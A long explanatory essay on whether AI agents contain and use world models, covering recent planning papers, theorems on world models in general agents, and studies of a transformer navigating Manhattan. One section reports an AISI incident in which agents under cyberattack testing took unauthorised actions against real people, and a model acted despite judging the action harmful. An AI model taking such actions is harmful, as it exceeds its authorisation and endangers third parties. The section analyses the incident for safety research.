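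In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model as a world model, which predicts what an agent would observe after each action. Before it acts, the agent chooses how many steps ahead to imagine. It then proposes actions, the world model predicts their results, and the agent reviews the whole imagined sequence.

With Qwen3-8B as the agent, and without training it further, this method completed 41.4% of ALFWorld tasks. ReAct, a standard method that alternates between reasoning and acting, completed 19.3%, and a tree search that used the language model as its own world model completed 28.6%.

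A second version trains the agent by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step is

task reward − λ × (number of steps imagined) − a fixed cost

where λ sets the price of imagining one more step. The agent therefore learns to look further ahead only when it is worth the cost. This version completed 88.6% of the tasks, compared with 70.7% for an agent trained only to imitate expert actions.

It is hard to say how much of that gain came from look-ahead, because Liu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include an agent that received the same reinforcement learning without the imagined futures. Before reinforcement learning, the agent that used imagined futures completed 71.4% of the tasks, barely more than the imitator.

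Success was highest when the model predicted three steps ahead, and declined with more steps as the predictions became less accurate.

### Better predictions without much better choices

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEvolver, a system that improves a world model without changing any network's weights. It records what happened after each action and retrieves similar cases when making a new prediction. When a prediction is wrong, it writes a rule to avoid the same mistake. The full system also withholds low-confidence predictions, measuring confidence by the average log probability of a prediction's tokens.

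With Gemma-4-26B as the world model, the share of predictions that exactly matched the next observation rose from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. The agent's success rate with ReAct rose much less, from 23.9% to 26.1% in ALFWorld and from 44.4% to 52.2% in ScienceWorld. A task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

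With GPT-5.4-mini, WorldEvolver did better than the agent alone in two of four settings and worse in the other two, and the differences could all have been due to chance. A stronger model may already be able to predict most of what a simulator would.

Zhang and colleagues also found that starting each ScienceWorld sequence with an empty memory reduced exact predictions from 51.6% to 20.7%. In a similar test of planning, clearing the memory before each task lowered success by only about a point, although the agent could still learn from its earlier attempts at that task. Many prediction errors probably didn't change which action the agent chose.

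Other world models made the agents worse. In the same tests, the training-free version of Imagine-then-Plan scored below an agent with no world model in seven of eight settings. This doesn't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' results, because they had trained their world model on the environments, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the agent's own language model without extra training.

### Training an agent to predict

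An agent can also learn about consequences during its own training. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens actions that led to reward but doesn't teach the network what each action did. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second objective, called PaW, which trains the network to predict the observation that follows each action.

Some parts of an observation are impossible to predict, such as a random product code on a shopping site. With the usual loss, −log p, the training signal for a token is proportional to 1 − p, so it is strongest for the tokens to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Lu and colleagues used the loss 1 − p instead, which gives a signal of p(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.01, this reduces the signal from 0.99 to about 0.01. Agents trained with the usual loss did worse than agents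 trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PaW raised the success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% in ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. To test whether the network was learning about consequences, the researchers shuffled the training data so that actions no longer matched their results. With the shuffled data, the success rate reached only 72.2% in ALFWorld and 61.2% in WebShop, so most of the gain depended on learning which action leads to which result.

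The trained agent doesn't write predictions or run a simulator when it acts. It may use what it has learned about consequences internally, in its activations, or the extra training may only have given it better habits. Lu and colleagues' results are compatible with either explanation.

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter agent to write a prediction before it acts. From examples of look-ahead alone, the model learned to write plausible forecasts in the right format, but they often had little to do with what happened next. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, it scored 37.4%, slightly below the 38.2% of a model trained without look-ahead.

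The researchers had more success when they taught prediction earlier. They inserted summaries of later events into a large collection of agent records and trained the model on these before teaching it the format. They then used reinforcement learning to reward forecasts whose key terms appeared in later events, and to improve the model's estimates of its own chance of success. The reward for an estimate q is

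I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. An estimate of 90% earns 0.99 after a success and −0.81 after a failure, while an estimate of 20% loses only 0.04 after a failure. The training also uses these estimates to help decide which actions to strengthen, so it gives the prediction a direct role in shaping the agent's choices.

The finished agent averaged 50.6% on the search questions, compared with 46.1% after ordinary training. The improvement in competition mathematics was smaller, from 28.0% to 29.5%. The agent still predicts the result of only one plan before each action, so, like the models that simulated only their preferred action, it has foresight but doesn't explicitly compare alternatives.

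### Judging an action harmful and taking it anyway

A gap between judgement and action also appeared in a safety test outside games. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when some agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents had access to the open internet and some of their safety filters were off. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the technical report, which counts 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet in 122 attempts, including those against real people and organisations, and states that no real-world harm resulted as far as AISI knows.

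In October, AISI published an analysis of why the model in the most serious case behaved this way. When researchers asked the model about the action separately, it often answered that the action would be harmful. It still took the action in replays of the test, and did so no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

A language model may correctly predict that an action will cause harm and still take it, because a choice depends on how much weight an agent gives each outcome as well as on what it expects to happen. Suppose an agent values completing a task at 10 and predicts harm that it would rate at 20 if asked. If it counts the harm in full, the action has a net value of 10 − 20 = −10, and the agent refuses. If training has led it to give the harm only 30% of that weight during a task, the net value is 10 − 6 = 4, and the agent goes ahead even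 though it predicts the same harm.

The agent might also be able to predict the harm but fail to do so while working, since a technical task may not prompt it to think about harm the way a direct question does. This would resemble the first failure in Qian and colleagues' experiments, where agents had an accurate simulator but didn't use it at the right time.

A third possibility is that the model believed it was in a simulation, where the action would hurt nobody. According to the technical report, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. If the model had only lacked this information, telling it that the people were real should have reduced the behaviour. But it may not have believed what it was told, so the replays don't rule out the simulation explanation.

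In its own assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests for biased reasoning and recklessness. Recklessness would fit an agent that gives too little weight to harm. Biased reasoning could distort the prediction itself, for example by leading the model to conclude that a real target was part of the test. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning in the model's training but could not find one.

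Researchers could separate some of these explanations by having the model state the likely consequences immediately before it acts. If it then did not act, it had probably been failing to make or use the prediction. If it predicted harm to a real person and acted anyway, it more likely gave that harm too little weight.

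## Must a capable agent contain a model of the world?

MuZero has a world model because its developers built one in, and the Sokoban agent learned part of one although nobody trained it to predict anything. Neither case shows whether an agent could become just as capable without a world model. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it could, because the world is its own best model and an agent can just keep sensing it and reacting.

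In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent does well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was designed or trained.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent observes the complete state and always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

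A goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Subgoals can form a sequence, and "or" can join alternative sequences into one goal. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order, then return to its charger. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence, so the robot's goal has a depth of three.

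No real agent is perfect, so the definition allows a failure rate, δ. For every goal with a depth of at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If a perfect agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. Richens and colleagues call an agent that meets this condition a bounded goal-conditioned agent.

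For any such agent with n above 1, an observer can estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 / 9), or about 0.24, when n is 11. When n is 101, it is at most √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.07. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate the model in its policy has to be.

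Depth can also make up for a lack of skill. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect one, has the same error limit of 0.07 when n is 901. For rare events, however, the limit can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.01, the limit at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, so such an agent could behave as if the event never happened.

### Reading a probability from a choice

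The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose the agent at the two doors can return to corridor A as often as it likes, and its task involves ten trips along the corridor. It can aim to reach the red room at most r times, or more than r times. It has to commit itself with its first action, say by turning left for "at most" and right for "more than". The corridor leads to the red room 8 times in 10, so the chances are:

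| r | At most r red rooms | More than r red rooms | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | right |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | right |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left when r reaches 8. An observer can infer from the switch that eight red rooms in ten is the typical result, and therefore that the probability is about 0.8.

A less reliable agent may switch at a slightly different point. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse option if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could still turn right when r is 8, because 38% is more than half of 62%, but it could not do so when r is 9. More trips give the observer a finer scale and a better estimate.

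The method needs only the agent's choices, so it would work on a system whose weights are secret. The agent also doesn't have to be competent at every goal, because the proof uses only n goals for each probability.

We can learn much less from an agent that pursues only single-step goals. Suppose it only has to choose the action most likely to put it in the red room next. If it prefers action A to action B, A's chance of success could be 0.8 or 0.01, as long as B's is no higher. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability, so such an agent doesn't need a world model.

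An agent with one long-term goal falls in between. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an observer who starts with no idea of what the environment is like gains a fixed amount of information about it by learning the best policy for one reward function. That amount, in bits, is the number of states multiplied by log₂ of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, it is about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and a computer typically uses 64 bits to store one of them. So the variety of goals is what forces a policy to contain a full model.

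### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. It allows agents to act at random, provided that δ is below one half. This condition matters because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the options in every either-or goal would succeed at least half as often as a perfect one, but nothing could be learned from its choices.

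The theorem also holds when the agent can't observe the full state, which is surprising, since some agents in such environments can hardly tell where they are. It holds because the goals have no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can wander at random and will eventually make all ten trips. Only the first choice requires knowledge, because the agent has to work out which total is more likely.

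Cifuentes points out that the result depends on defining goals by the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observed nothing would need to know nothing about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Real tasks nearly always have such a penalty, so the extension is less general than it appears.

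A second result in the same work needs only very simple goals. Suppose a perfect agent can aim either to reach a red room on several trips in a row or to end a single trip elsewhere. If each trip has a 0.8 probability of ending in a red room, the agent will choose seven red rooms in a row, with a chance of 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21, over the single miss, with a chance of 0.20. It will choose the miss over eight in a row, which has a chance of only 0.17. An observer who sees these two choices can conclude that the probability lies between about 0.797 and 0.812.

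In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that is not told which environment it is in. For example, two buildings might look identical at the doors but have the corridors swapped in one of them, so that door A is worth 8 and door B 6 in the first building, and the reverse in the second. An agent that can't tell the buildings apart could toss a coin, which would earn it an average of 7 in each, 1 less than the better door is worth. To do better than that in both buildings, it has to arrive at the doors with something in memory that distinguishes the buildings.

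The agent might remember only "second building", which is far less than a map. Yamin and colleagues show that the transition probabilities can be decoded from the agent's memory if that memory also contains enough information to estimate the value of each action for a suitable set of one-step goals.

### How much competence is realistic?

The theorem assumes broad competence, which is hard to achieve. Suppose an agent is 95% as likely as a perfect agent to succeed at one difficult step. If a goal repeats that step 50 times, the agent may be only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, as likely to achieve the goal as a perfect agent. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and goal can't keep its failure rate within any fixed limit below 1 on goals of unlimited depth.

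Their alternative is to test one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its choices must reflect the right probability there, whatever it does elsewhere. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.08 at n = 11, about a third of the original limit, and at most 0.04 at n = 101, about half. But part of this error doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, so the original limit is tighter for very deep goals. The test also requires someone to know the true probability in advance, so it is more useful for checking an agent than for learning about an unknown world.

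Lu and colleagues tried this in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door in places where the agent had passed the test, it fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent planned with an explicit, incomplete model, so the experiment tested the method of checking models, not whether agents develop them.

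In practice, it may still be possible to recover a world model from an agent whose competence is broad but uneven. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers still recovered the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

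### Information without simulation

Even an agent that meets every condition may not plan. The answers in the corridor example would fit on a card that reads "right up to 7, left from 8". Anyone can work out the probability of 0.8 from the card, but the card doesn't simulate any trips. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could satisfy the theorem through amortised planning or through search.

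In practice, a capable agent is unlikely to consist entirely of such cards, because the number of possible goals grows so quickly with depth that no network could store a separate answer for each. A network of limited size would probably have to store something like the probabilities and calculate its answers from them. The theorem makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

An observer who relies on behaviour can also underestimate an agent. The agent may have a good world model and still choose badly because of planning mistakes. A transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan shows how easily this can happen.

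### An impossible map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes and another from shortest routes under varying traffic. A third learned from 91 million random walks, which wander before they reach their destination.

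The models did very well on ordinary tests. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. On new trips, the shortest-route model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

But a model can make legal moves without keeping track of anything. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

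They therefore used harder tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The random-walk model passed about half the time, and the other two passed 10% of the time or less. The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. It included streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips didn't seem to explain the problem.

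Finally, they forced the taxis to take detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with either a random legal turn or the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest-route model, random turns | Random-walk model, random turns | Random-walk model, least likely turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
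| 1% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% | 51% |

(The figures are the share of routes that were valid.)

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was very far from recovering the real street map.

### The map inside the model

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations from all the times the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting patterns identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

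To test whether the model used these patterns, the researchers removed the pattern for the taxi's true intersection and added the pattern for an intersection next to the destination. If the model relied on the patterns, it should make the move that leads to the destination from that second intersection. It did so at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, and in more than half of the attempts for 94% of them. In a smaller set of 200 attempts, the edit worked 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used patterns for random intersections.

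The model also represented the streets, so it had a world model as well as a record of the taxi's position. When the researchers added the pattern for an intersection and then gave the model a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most in 76.6% of cases. During ordinary rides, probes of the model's activations identified the next intersection correctly 89.2% of the time.

The taxi reaches its destination by following what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern that represents the direction from the current intersection to the goal. Setting the compass to a new direction made the taxi head that way. Removing the compass cut the model's success rate for destinations 18 to 32 moves away from 94% to 23%, although about 99.5% of its moves were still legal.

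### Where the taxi goes wrong

If the map is this good, something else must explain the illegal turns. The model has to fit patterns for more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activation space, so the patterns overlap. Normally the pattern for the true intersection is by far the strongest. When it weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may make a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

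Many of these mistakes do no harm. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one. The model also uses its recent positions to correct its estimate.

Serious errors are most common late in a long ride, when the taxi is still far from its destination. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1% of all positions in ordinary rides. In the test used to reconstruct the map, they made up 5.4% of positions and accounted for 57% of illegal turns. Repeated detours also put the taxi in this unfamiliar situation.

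Beckmann and colleagues checked this explanation by strengthening the pattern for the true intersection after every move. In the map test, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In the detour test, with forced turns 75% of the time, the share of successful rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. (The starting figure is higher than the 51% in the original study, which had a standard error of 5 points.)

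They also looked again at 146 pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the model had the right position at the end of both routes. The errors came later, during long continuations.

### What survives of the first conclusion

The random-walk model does have a faithful map, so the claim that it was very far from recovering one is wrong. But, as Vafa and colleagues found, it navigates unreliably in unfamiliar conditions. More than a quarter of the detour rides failed even when the researchers kept giving the model its current location.

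The original conclusion holds up better for the models trained on shortest routes:

| Training data | Intersections identified reliably | Typical error of the compass | Rides with no illegal turn | Successful detour rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 25.8° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 17.1% | 23.2° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 18.1° | 91.5% | 63.1% |
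| Random walks, smaller model | 99.7% | 17.3° | 96.7% | 77.5% |

The failure on detours isn't in doubt, but the map figures for the first two models may be too low. The original study's probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the shortest-route model, so the network may store its position in a form that the newer method detects poorly.

This pattern fits the theorem. On a street map, each turn has one possible result, so P is always 0 or 1 and the error limit is zero. An agent that met the definition, even with a high failure rate, would therefore have to contain the whole map. The shortest-route model is far from meeting it. Its one narrow task never takes it off the best route, so it can do that task well without knowing the streets it never uses. Random walks cover many more situations, and predicting them well requires much more of the map.

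### Good orbits and no law of gravity

A model might represent the structure of one task but be unable to apply the same knowledge to another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this with an "inductive bias probe". They train a model further on many small sets of new data and examine its predictions for cases outside those sets. If the model has learned the underlying world model, it should treat two situations alike when their true states are the same and differently when they aren't.

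Their main example follows the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of the planets from geometric patterns, and Isaac Newton later explained those paths with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

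They then trained it to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system. It predicted the remaining forces poorly. In a larger test on many solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The program found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples, and some of the formulas left out distance. When they applied the same procedure to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

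The comparison across solar systems is somewhat unfair because only the comparison model received the planet's mass. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so a model given only positions can learn little about the mass. This matters less for the test in our solar system, where the same few planets appear in the training examples and the questions.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in models trained on the board game Othello. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They suggest that such models group positions by their legal next moves, and so learn only as much about the board as they need to identify those moves.

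The taxi model also groups intersections by their legal moves, yet it distinguishes nearly all of them. As a smaller taxi model trained, the grouping appeared early and the individual intersections became distinct later. A model can therefore group intersections by legal moves and still have a good map. The orbit and Othello experiments test whether a model uses its knowledge when it learns something new, and a model that doesn't may still contain that knowledge.

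### Map, position and route

A driver needs a map, must know where they are on it, and must choose a route. The taxi experiments changed these abilities separately. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the record of earlier positions on rides of about 30 moves, they could identify the taxi's current intersection only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. The edit didn't alter the network's weights, so the network kept everything it had learned about the streets. With the compass removed instead, the taxi kept to real streets but lost its way.

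Models with equally good maps can also differ in how reliably they identify their position. The smaller random-walk model in the table confuses intersections about a third as often as the larger one, which probably explains why it handles detours better.

The taxi model least resembles a planner in how it chooses a route. Although it has a world model, it chooses between legal turns mainly by favouring those that point towards the destination, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it compares complete routes.

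It also normally takes indirect routes, because it learned to imitate random walks. On trips of 10 to 25 moves, its successful rides were on average 3.7 times as long as necessary. The researchers reduced this to 1.26 times by changing a single pattern in its activations, although slightly fewer rides reached the destination. The model could therefore already travel much more directly than it had been trained to. The shortest-route model, which has a much poorer map by the same measures, finds the best route on 97% of ordinary trips.

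## Is planning a different kind of intelligence from fluency?

One taxi driver has memorised thousands of good routes, and another works out each route from a map. They can give identical service until a bridge closes and a trip needs a route the first driver hasn't memorised. Whether they have different kinds of intelligence depends on what "different in kind" means.

A "different kind of intelligence" could mean a different mechanism, as when one driver recalls a memorised route while another uses a map to construct several and compare them. It could also mean a different training objective, such as earning more for quick arrivals rather than imitating experienced drivers. Or it could mean a different pattern of success when goals and circumstances change. If a bridge is closed, the driver with the map finds another way across the river, but the driver who relies on memorised routes may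 not.

These differences don't always occur together. The Sokoban agent learned only from reward, as model-free learners do, but its network predicts pushes and discards routes that fail. The chess network trained on Stockfish's estimates doesn't search, yet it plays at grandmaster level against people, so the difference in mechanism is hard to see in an ordinary game.

### Trying actions in imagination

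In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) classifies creatures by how they find good actions. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions in the world and repeat the ones that work. This trial and error works well as long as an early mistake isn't fatal. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, reject bad actions before trying them, which in Popper's words "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

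Dennett argues that a Popperian creature needs an "inner environment" that mostly favours the actions the real world would reward. This inner environment has to contain a lot of information about how the outside world behaves, but it doesn't have to be a replica of it. It is very close to what AI researchers call a world model.

Two creatures can also make the same thing in different ways. A child could copy a weaverbird's nest step by step, and a film of the two at work would show almost the same process. Dennett suggests telling them apart by how each responds to something abnormal. Beavers, for example, can't stand the sound of running water, which helps them build good dams. When a researcher played recordings of it through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud, even though there was no water to stop.

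In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposes a Popperian agent with two ways of acting. In Mode-1 it follows a policy, while in Mode-2 it uses model predictive control, revising a proposed sequence of actions to lower the total cost of the states it predicts. LeCun gives the example of a car taking a bend too fast. A reinforcement learning system may need thousands of trials to learn that this ends badly, while a person can predict the skid.

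LeCun's *World Models* (2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University, describes agents based on language models as Mode-1 systems with no way to imagine the effects of their actions. His company, AMI Labs, is building agents that search over predicted consequences instead. In October, LeCun said in Seoul that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most information in the real world is much harder to predict. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also reports him saying that teenagers learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a fully autonomous car.

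LeCun's account of what language models can't do has changed. In slides, LeCun (2024) warned that "we are easily fooled by their fluency" and listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the models' weaknesses. By 2026, his complaint was that AI could win the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't clear a dinner table. This narrower claim about the physical world is easier to defend. World Labs, which also builds world models, says that almost all recent robot demonstrations took place in tightly controlled laboratories, with few objects and short tasks.

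Gemini 3.1 Pro planned well in the disguised Spanner domain, so the claim that language-model agents can't imagine the effects of actions is too strong.

An older argument that planning differs from fluency relied on the network's design. When GPT-4 was the leading example, the writer Cal Newport argued that language models would never truly plan, because information flows through their layers in one direction and they can't repeat a calculation. One failure he cited was on a simple puzzle in which one number on the left of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 must be changed to make the total 106 (the 4 becomes a 6). A reader replied that the model adds each token to its input before it produces the next, so the whole process is a loop. Reasoning models depend on that loop. The network's design therefore limits how much a model can work out before producing each token, but not how much it can work out over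 a long answer.

### What people say and what happens

Richard Sutton, who developed many of the main methods of reinforcement learning, says in a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, that language models are trained to predict "what a person would say", not what will happen. He doubts that imitating people, who have world models, gives language models one of their own. He also argues that predicting the next token isn't a real goal, because the prediction doesn't change the world, and that the models don't learn from being wrong once they are in use.

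The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replies that a model will give a prediction if asked how a user is likely to respond. Sutton doesn't consider this a substantive prediction, because an unexpected response wouldn't change the model.

In the door example, Sutton's distinction matters when visitors are selective about what they record in their diaries. If every visitor recorded what happened, predicting the diaries would be the same as predicting the rooms. Suppose door A leads to the red room only 55% of the time, which makes it worth 5.5, while door B is worth 6. Of 200 visitors to door A, 110 find the red room and all of them write about it. The other 90 find the empty room, and only half of them write about it. The diaries then contain 110 red rooms and 45 empty ones, so a network trained on them gives "red" a probability of 71%. A planner using that figure would value door A at 7.1 and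 wrongly choose it over door B. An agent that opened the doors itself would soon correct the mistake.

This is a good reason to want agents that learn from experience, but it doesn't show that training on text is a bad way to begin. Patel suggests that imitation gives a model reasonable first attempts, which it can then improve through experience. Sutton replies that methods that learn from experience alone have always outperformed those built on human knowledge. AlphaZero, which used no human games, supports Sutton's view. But in mathematics and programming, the evidence so far supports Patel's, because reasoning models begin by predicting text and then learn from answers that a program has checked.

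Sutton treats mathematics as a special case. He describes finding a proof as "more like standard planning" and accepts that a system can in some way have the goal of finding one. A system can work out what follows from an axiom without experiments, but an agent has to learn what happens when it pushes a cup. Sutton and LeCun therefore agree more about the physical world than about language models in general.

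### Habits made from plans

LeCun's own design supports the case for a continuum between planning and fluency. Mode-2 planning uses the agent's only world model, which can work on just one task at a time. LeCun therefore proposes training a policy to reproduce the results of planning, which "compiles" the skill into a quick response (amortised planning). The policy can also suggest a starting point the next time the agent plans. Fluent prediction can involve planning too, since a model that writes "an" before "accountant" has had to look ahead to predict well.

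LeCun describes predicting future inputs as a special case of pattern completion. On this view, a world model and a fluent language model learn in the same general way and differ mainly in what they complete. Planning requires comparing the completions as well as producing them.

Zhu gives the idea a mathematical form. A policy and a world model are both conditional predictions from one joint distribution over actions and outcomes. In the original diaries, where 30% of visitors chose door A, the joint distribution is:

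| Door and room | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Door A, red room | 24% |
| Door A, empty room | 6% |
| Door B, blue room | 70% |

The table gives the policy (30% of visitors choose door A) and the world model (after door A, the chance of red is 24 / 30 = 80%). It also shows which action goes with a particular outcome, since everyone who reached the red room had chosen door A. An agent that wanted to reach the red room could use the table this way to choose door A without any search. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that some psychologists model human planning similarly, with a person imagining a high return and inferring which decisions could lead to it.

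But an agent that conditions on a good outcome can still choose badly. Suppose door C gives a reward of 100 once in 1,000 visits and nothing otherwise. If no other door ever gives 100, an agent that picks the door associated with the highest reward will choose C, even though its average reward is only 0.1 per visit. The agent avoids this mistake by weighting each outcome by its probability and then comparing the doors. One network can make all the predictions a planner needs, but the comparison is still a separate operation.

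People do much less of this comparing than a full search would require. On the "plan-until-habit" account, looking further ahead before relying on habit is worthwhile only if it could change the choice. Suppose that, from habit, a person values door A at 8 and door B at 6, but there is a 10% chance that the corridor to door A is blocked, which would make door A worth nothing. Without checking, the best choice is still door A, which is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average. Someone who checks first can switch to door B if the corridor is blocked, which raises the average to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8. Checking therefore adds 0.6 on average, so it is worthwhile only if the time and effort it takes are worth less than that.

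Kuperwajs and colleagues report that this account reproduces several features of human behaviour, including shallower planning under time pressure and a gradual shift from planning to habit with practice. People also abandon unpromising lines early. They sometimes plan when they receive a reward or while they rest, so a choice that looks like a habit may depend on an earlier plan.

Using a world model doesn't require deliberation either. In ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026), the roboticist Martial Hebert points out that people with a sore knee change how they walk without thinking about it. He attributes this to a general model somewhere in the brain and nervous system.

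Mechanisms can lie on a continuum and still differ in important ways. Dennett (2018) calls his own classification idealised and oversimplified, and acknowledges that Darwin was a thorough gradualist, but defends the classification as a way of marking a few landmarks.

### Could stored answers do everything a planner does?

A table of stored answers can copy a planner exactly on any fixed set of cases. Someone can run the planner on each case, write down what it does, and build a machine that looks up the answers. The machine gets the same score as the planner without comparing any options, so high scores on known cases can't prove that a system plans.

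The size of the table depends on how many situations it must cover. The usual reply is that it would be impossibly large, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. But with a fixed start, a fixed goal and a predictable world, a 20-step plan takes only 20 entries, even if ten options at each step give the planner 10²⁰ sequences to consider. The table grows when actions have unpredictable results. If each action can have ten results, about 10¹⁹ histories are possible by the time the agent chooses its twentieth action. A table with an answer for every history up to that point needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill 11 million one-terabyte drives at one byte each.

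Different histories often lead to the same state, so a table of states can be much smaller than a table of histories. Ten blocks can be arranged in about 59 million ways. But if any arrangement can be the start and any can be the goal, the table needs about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, one for each pair.

No existing network could store that many separate answers. But a network could solve these problems without comparing plans, because a short routine that first puts every block on the table solves all of them.

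Changing the problem is a better test. Suppose the table now has space for only three blocks. Any stored answer that requires a fourth block on the table no longer works, and the routine fails when it runs out of room. A planner needs only the new rule to search for sequences that use the three spaces well, though the search may take longer. Someone could compile new stored answers for each new rule, but matching a planner this way requires using foresight to work out the answers in advance.

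A trained network probably falls between the table and the planner. It doesn't have room to store every answer, so it has to learn regularities. These may be a routine, a set of values or a model of how blocks move. How much the network can still do after the change will show which of these it has learned.

### A bundle of abilities

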